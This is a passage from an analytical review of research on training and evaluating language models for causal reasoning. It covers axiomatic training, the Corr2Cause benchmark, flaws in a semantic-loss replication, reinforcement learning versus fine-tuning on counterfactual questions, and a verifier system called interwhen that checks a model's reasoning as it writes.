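This pattern is strange because Corr2Cause requires a model to infer a graph from independence statements, which is what d-separation is about, while the transitivity data contain no independence statements. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that transitivity training helps Llama tell direct causes from indirect ones. The comparison is also uneven, since the transitivity set had 300,000 examples and the d-separation set had 175,000.

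The last row of the table suggests another possibility, that Llama looks only at the type of question and ignores the premise. Jin and colleagues' separate results for each type of hypothesis imply that about a third of the collider questions have the answer Yes, a much higher share than for any other type. A model could therefore reach an F1 of 0.34 from the type of question alone. There is no evidence that Llama does this, but its F1 of 0.37 is too close to 0.34 to show that it infers causal graphs.

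### Training on the benchmark itself

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause's training items. The best, a version of the language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.95. Its score fell to 0.55 when they reworded the hypotheses, and to 0.68 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y.

The way Jin and colleagues built their graphs may explain part of the second drop. They numbered the variables and allowed arrows only from lower to higher numbers. If the letters follow this numbering, a later letter never causes an earlier one, and a model can learn a shortcut similar to the order-of-mention rule.

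In the 2024 version of the axiomatic training paper, Vashishtha and colleagues similarly trained a small transformer on Corr2Cause-style items with three or four variables and tested it on items with five. It scored 64%, compared with 58% for GPT-4. In the original benchmark, only 13% of the five-variable items have the answer Yes, so always answering No would score 87%. A score of 64% is therefore good only if the test was more balanced.

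The 2025 experiment is a stricter test of the method, because Llama trained only on the axioms and never saw a Corr2Cause item.

### A replication that gave constant answers

Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) report a much worse outcome in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a Google model about a thirtieth the size of Llama 8B, on 50,000 examples of each rule. The model trained on transitivity answered Yes to all 50,000 questions in five test sets, and the model trained on d-separation nearly always answered No.

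They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable for causal reasoning, and propose adding a "semantic loss". With it, the transitivity model gave varied answers and its average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 70.4%. But the test sets are so unbalanced that these averages are not very informative.

| Test set | Always Yes (the model without semantic loss) | With semantic loss | Always No (calculated) |
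|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | 100% | 64.6% | 0% |
| Branched graphs | 2.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Reversed chains | 2.3% | 56.9% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled sentences | 0.2% | 69.7% | 99.9% |
| Longer names | 34.4% | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Average | 27.7% | 70.4% | 72.3% |

Always answering No would score higher than the repaired model, and Gemma scored 70.1% without fine-tuning. On a separate test of 1,000 harder questions, 708 had the answer Yes, so the constant model scored 70.8% and the repaired one 69.8%. All five test sets have the same number of Yes answers for the d-separation model as for the transitivity model, which suggests that the d-separation model was answering transitivity questions.

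The semantic loss doesn't add any information either. For transitivity, Deshmukh and Gupta define it as

$$-\log(c+\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $c$ is the model's probability for Yes if a path exists and for No otherwise. But whether a path exists is exactly what determines the correct label. So $c$ is the probability of the correct label, and the semantic loss is the ordinary loss again. Adding it with a weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.30 multiplies the ordinary loss by 1.05 to 1.30, which should have little effect on training.

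For d-separation, the paper's formula gives $c$ as the probability of Yes when the variables are *not* d-separated. The training question is whether they are d-separated, so this rewards the wrong answer.

Gemma's constant answers still show that fine-tuning can fail completely while accuracy on an unbalanced test looks respectable. The fine-tuned Llama did not fail this way, since it scored about 0.95 on chains where the original model was at chance. The cause of Gemma's failure remains unclear. Vashishtha and colleagues had used equal numbers of Yes and No answers in their transitivity training data, so a constant answer would have been right only half the time.

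### Reasoning models and the benchmarks today

GPT-4's F1 of 0.29 on Corr2Cause dates from April 2023 and is no longer a useful standard. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Their prompt described a standard procedure for this kind of problem, the PC algorithm:

1. Link all variables that correlate.
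2. Remove the link between any two variables that the premise calls independent, with or without other variables known.
3. Find the colliders.
4. Work out the direction of as many remaining links as possible.
5. Check whether the hypothesis holds in every graph that is still possible.

With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.65. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then split the procedure into four prompts and had a program pass the results from one to the next. This raised the F1 scores to 0.84 and 0.80, and o3-mini's accuracy to 95%. Neither model was fine-tuned for the task, yet both did far better than Llama did after axiomatic training. However, they had a large advantage, since the prompt gave them the method and they could write thousands of tokens per question.

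Some researchers still cite the old results as if they were current. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites Corr2Cause as evidence that language models barely beat chance. Yet in the paper's own experiment, GPT-5.2 reconstructed a causal graph of eight medical variables almost perfectly. The model may have remembered the graph, which is a well-known textbook example.

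Researchers still use Corr2Cause, and models can still fail on individual items. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) shows a five-variable item on which a model wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning and got the answer wrong. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends the benchmark to between seven and 24 variables and reports that performance degrades. Other work has moved on to more practical tasks. *CausalDS* (2026), for example, tests models including GPT-6 on causal questions in data analysis.

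CLEAR has had less attention, and its reference scores still come from models of 2023 and 2024.

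## Whether this is causal reasoning, and whether it can be relied on

The transitivity task can be solved exactly without learning. A simple search program that follows the arrows forwards from X examines each arrow at most once and is right on graphs of any size. The best version of the small transformer trained on the mixed set got 22% of the questions wrong on forward chains of 15 variables.

A critic can object that the model learned to search a graph, and not very well, and that this has little to do with causation. All the labels would stay the same if every premise said "There is a one-way street from X to Y" and every question asked "Can you drive from X to Y?"

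Vashishtha and colleagues partly accept this, since they call the task "graph traversal". They define causal reasoning as any set of procedures that follows predefined rules specific to causality. By that definition, a model that applies the transitivity rule correctly is reasoning causally, but so is the search program.

Their better reply is that the training transfers. A search program can only process arrows, while a language model that has learned the rule might improve on other causal problems. The main evidence comes from Corr2Cause, where transitivity training doubled Llama's F1, although a model could score almost as high by looking only at the type of question. Vashishtha and colleagues report that the gain was largest on questions about direct causes, which a model has to distinguish from indirect ones. But in the transitivity data the label is Yes for both, so the training never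 rewards a model for distinguishing them.

### Causation is not always transitive

Even a perfect path search can give a wrong answer about causes. Suppose an operator sets a pump to slow or medium. The pump normally runs at the chosen speed, but a hidden fault sometimes makes it run dangerously fast whatever the setting. An alarm sounds only at the dangerous speed.

Let X be the setting (0 or 1), A the speed (0, 1 or 2) and Y the alarm. X affects A, because changing the setting changes the speed whenever there is no fault. A affects Y, because forcing the pump to speed 2 sets off the alarm. But X never affects Y, because the alarm sounds exactly when the fault occurs. Axiomatic training would label "Does X cause Y?" as Yes.

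The assumption of no hidden common causes doesn't rule out this case, because the fault affects the alarm only through the speed and so isn't a separate cause of both the speed and the alarm.

The example does need three speeds. In a single chain where A can only be 0 or 1, the effect of X on Y is the product of the two effects along the chain:

$$\begin{aligned}&P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) - P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}0)) \\ &= [P(A{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) - P(A{=}1 \mid do(X{=}0))] \\ &\quad \times [P(Y{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1)) - P(Y{=}1 \mid do(A{=}0))]\end{aligned}$$

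This is zero only if one of the factors is zero. With three values, X can move A between two values that make no difference to Y.

Galles and Pearl's stability assumption excludes the pump example, though less obviously than it excludes two influences that cancel out. In the pump, X has no effect on Y, however often the fault occurs. X would affect Y only if the equations changed, for example so that the alarm was slightly more likely to sound at medium speed than at slow speed. Stability must cover such changes, because it implies that X is irrelevant to Y only if there is no path between them, and here there is one.

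Sadeghi and Soo assume that cause is transitive, and they also derive this from other conditions. The most important of these is singleton-transitivity. It requires that if X and Y are independent both before and after A is known, then A is independent of X or of Y. The pump violates this condition. The setting and the alarm are independent, and they remain so once the speed is known, because the speed alone determines whether the alarm sounds. But the speed depends on the setting, and the alarm depends on the speed.

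Sadeghi and Soo note that faithfulness also implies transitivity in causal models made of equations. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. The pump doesn't meet this condition either.

So both systems rule out such cases by assumption. The assumption is reasonable when every change in a cause makes at least a small difference to its effect, but less reasonable for alarms, fuses and safety valves, which people design to ignore changes below a threshold.

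A No answer is safer than a Yes. Bonet, who doesn't assume stability, proves that if X affects Y, there must be a directed path from X to Y. So if the premise lists every arrow and there is no path from X to Y, X does not affect Y. A path shows only that X might affect Y.

### What the premise already supplies

In axiomatic training, the premise states the whole graph, whereas in science, finding the arrows is often the hard part. Sadeghi and Soo's theory instead starts from the results of intervening on single variables and derives the graph from them.

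The method also leaves out hidden common causes. These don't change the answer to a transitivity question, but they can make two variables correlated when the listed arrows imply they are independent.

The examples also contain no probabilities, so a model can't learn from them how large an effect is. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained models on questions about the size of effects. Their worked solution has seven steps, and finding a directed path from cause to outcome is only the first. The solver must then establish that the effect can be calculated from the available data, choose which other variables to adjust for, write the formula, look up the probabilities, do the arithmetic and interpret the result.

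### Did GPT-4 learn the rules from the web?

Vashishtha and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4 succeeds on transitivity questions because it has already had a form of axiomatic training, from the many imperfect demonstrations of causal rules in web text. They also propose adding clean demonstrations to the pretraining or fine-tuning data of small models such as Phi-3, to bring their accuracy closer to GPT-4's.

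They test neither idea directly. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such text. The existing results are only weak evidence for it. GPT-4 did much better on transitivity, which is common in everyday writing, than on d-separation, which appears mainly in technical texts. But d-separation may just be harder. GPT-4 could also have learned to follow paths from computer code, family trees or travel directions, none of which demonstrate a causal axiom.

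The fine-tuned Llama is a closer test of the proposal, and its accuracy on d-separation rose well above chance. That supports adding demonstrations in fine-tuning, at least for the rule being taught, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers mixed them into the far larger and more varied pretraining data.

### Counterfactual questions

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai, Sharma and colleagues, October 2025) studies counterfactual reasoning, a harder kind of causal reasoning. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. The paper turns such questions into short computer programs with a hidden input.

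One of their programs takes a number x and draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is 15 or less, the result is r − x. If x is larger, the result is x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose x was 10 and the result was −6. What would the result have been if x had been 20? The answer takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden value from what happened. Since r − 10 = −6, r was 4.
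2. **Intervention:** change x to 20 and keep r at 4.
3. **Prediction:** run the program again. The result is 20 + 4 = 24.

If the question reveals r, the first step is unnecessary and the problem becomes an ordinary interventional one. The paper points out that many earlier tests of "counterfactual" reasoning had this flaw. A model given full information about the causal graph, with no hidden factors, can change the input and reason forwards. The questions in axiomatic training don't require abduction either.

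Strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were 25–40% less accurate on the version of each problem that required them to infer the hidden value. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because several hidden values can fit the same observation, and a fully correct answer must then include every possible result.

They then trained small Qwen models from Alibaba on programs with simple if-else conditions. One group learned by imitation, through fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. The other group learned by reinforcement learning, in which each model tried to solve the problems itself and a program rewarded it when its final answer was exactly right. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the seven-billion-parameter model and two larger ones.

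| Model | If-else, as in training | Longer if-else | Several hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 7B after imitation | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B after reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 72B, no extra training | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

According to the abstract, imitation lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The results in the table are more mixed. Imitation helped with longer programs and with several hidden inputs, and hurt only on while loops, where the model's score was already close to zero. Reinforcement learning helped on all four kinds of problem, though it reached only 8.1% on while loops. It also improved performance on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee, where imitation failed.

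On unfamiliar problems, the models trained by imitation often assumed an arbitrary hidden value or tried every possibility in turn. The models trained by reinforcement learning usually planned the three steps correctly and then made mistakes in the calculations.

This result gives some reason to doubt that a model can learn causal reasoning from correct examples alone. It doesn't rule that out, because the imitation experiment used another model's long solutions to programming problems, which are very different from symbolic questions with one-word answers. Researchers could also combine training on examples with reinforcement learning. A program already computes the correct label for every axiomatic example, so they could use the same examples and reward the model for correct answers.

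### When does reinforcement learning help?

In December 2025, Lu, Zhao and colleagues reported results that depended more on the conditions in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They gave the model a description of a graph of ten variables with all its probabilities and asked it to calculate another probability. The questions covered what an observation implies, the effect of an intervention, and counterfactuals.

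When Qwen models were trained and tested on the same type of question, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on questions about observations and interventions in models with at least seven billion parameters, but did worse at three billion. On counterfactual questions, it did worse at every size. The comparison also favored reinforcement learning, because its models could write out their reasoning while the fine-tuned ones had to answer directly.

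Lu and colleagues attribute the failures partly to what the models could do before training. The smallest model attempted the calculations at that stage but rarely got them right, so it seldom earned a reward for them. After training, it often skipped them and guessed. On counterfactuals, the models they examined never set up the standard method, and describing it in the prompt barely helped. This may explain why the results differ from those in *Executable Counterfactuals*, where the models could already solve some of the problems before training.

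Results published by Chen and colleagues in February 2026 are much more favourable to reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters and tested it on CaLM, a benchmark of numerical causal questions. All the methods began from the same short fine-tuning stage, after which the model scored 51.0%. From that starting point, further fine-tuning on written solutions raised the score to 70.2%, while the best reinforcement learning method, GRPO, raised it to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% without special training.

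The gap widened when they removed the instruction naming the quantity to calculate. The fine-tuned model fell to 39.5%, while the two models trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts averaged 89.6%. This comparison is fairer than Lu and colleagues' main one because the fine-tuned model had learned from full written solutions.

However, the answer key for the worked example in this study is wrong. The example gives the probability that the variable "appearance" is high as 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases where congestion was low, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, but the key gives the answer as Yes because the solution subtracts the probabilities in the wrong order for this question.

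Chen and colleagues used the same method as CaLM to build their training questions. If the benchmark has the same fault, part of their model's advantage comes from learning the answer key's convention, since reinforcement learning trains a model to match the key even where the key is wrong. The trained model scored 90% on this type of question, and o3 scored 30%.

### Checking answers while a model reasons

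All of these methods try to make correct answers more likely. But even when a model is right 95% of the time, nothing marks which answers are wrong. Its accuracy also may not carry over to other kinds of question, as happened with the forward-only model on reversed chains. By contrast, a programmer can prove that a path search works on every graph.

Sharma's more recent work deals with this problem directly. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026), on which Sharma is one of two senior authors, argues that in law, healthcare and the physical world each answer must be correct, and that "merely having a high probability of producing the correct answer is not sufficient". This is a stricter standard than the one used for axiomatic training, where success meant higher average accuracy on test questions.

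Their system, interwhen, leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks its reasoning as it writes:

1. At regular intervals, the system copies the reasoning so far and asks the copy to state its progress in a fixed format, such as the moves made in a maze.
2. A separate program, the verifier, checks this statement while the original model continues writing.
3. If the verifier finds an error, the system deletes everything written since the copy was made, inserts an explanation of the error and lets the model continue from there.
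4. After too many failed corrections (the limit is five), the system returns "No solution".

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, an open model that reasons at length before answering. The last column compares how much text is generated, including the copies, with how much the model generates on its own.

| Task | What the verifier checks | Accuracy alone | With interwhen | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
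| Maze | Moves are legal and turns are counted correctly | 88.5% | 98.6% | 133% |
| Spatial map | Claims agree with the stated positions | 74.7% | 87.5% | 153% |
| Game of 24 | The expression uses the four given numbers once each and equals 24 | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% |
| Hardest logic puzzles | Assignments agree with the clues | 79.2% | 89.6% | 103% |
| Writing code | The code compiles | 56.1% | 71.6% | 134% |
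| Writing specifications | The specification compiles | 25.4% | 37.0% | 127% |

In the Game of 24, the system generates less text because it can stop as soon as the verifier confirms a solution. A language model was a poor substitute for a real verifier. When Qwen wrote four programs and judged which was best, accuracy on the coding task was 56.6%, almost the same as with a single attempt.

Bhat and colleagues guarantee only that the answers their system returns satisfy the given verifiers, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the verifier. In the Game of 24, any answer that passes is correct. In the coding task, the verifier confirms that the program compiles, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, which helps explain why accuracy is only 71.6%. The system also depends on the copy to report the model's progress accurately, since the verifier checks only that report.

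Someone also has to supply the verifier. The researchers chose test tasks for which verifiers already existed or were easy to write, none of them about causation. They call building verifiers for general reasoning an important future challenge.

A verifier for the questions in axiomatic training would be easy to write, because it only needs to run the path search. But that program could answer the questions by itself, and the language model would be useful mainly for turning ordinary text into a graph. A path search can't check whether that graph is right. It also can't check whether transitivity applies, so it would accept the false conclusion that the pump's setting affects the alarm.
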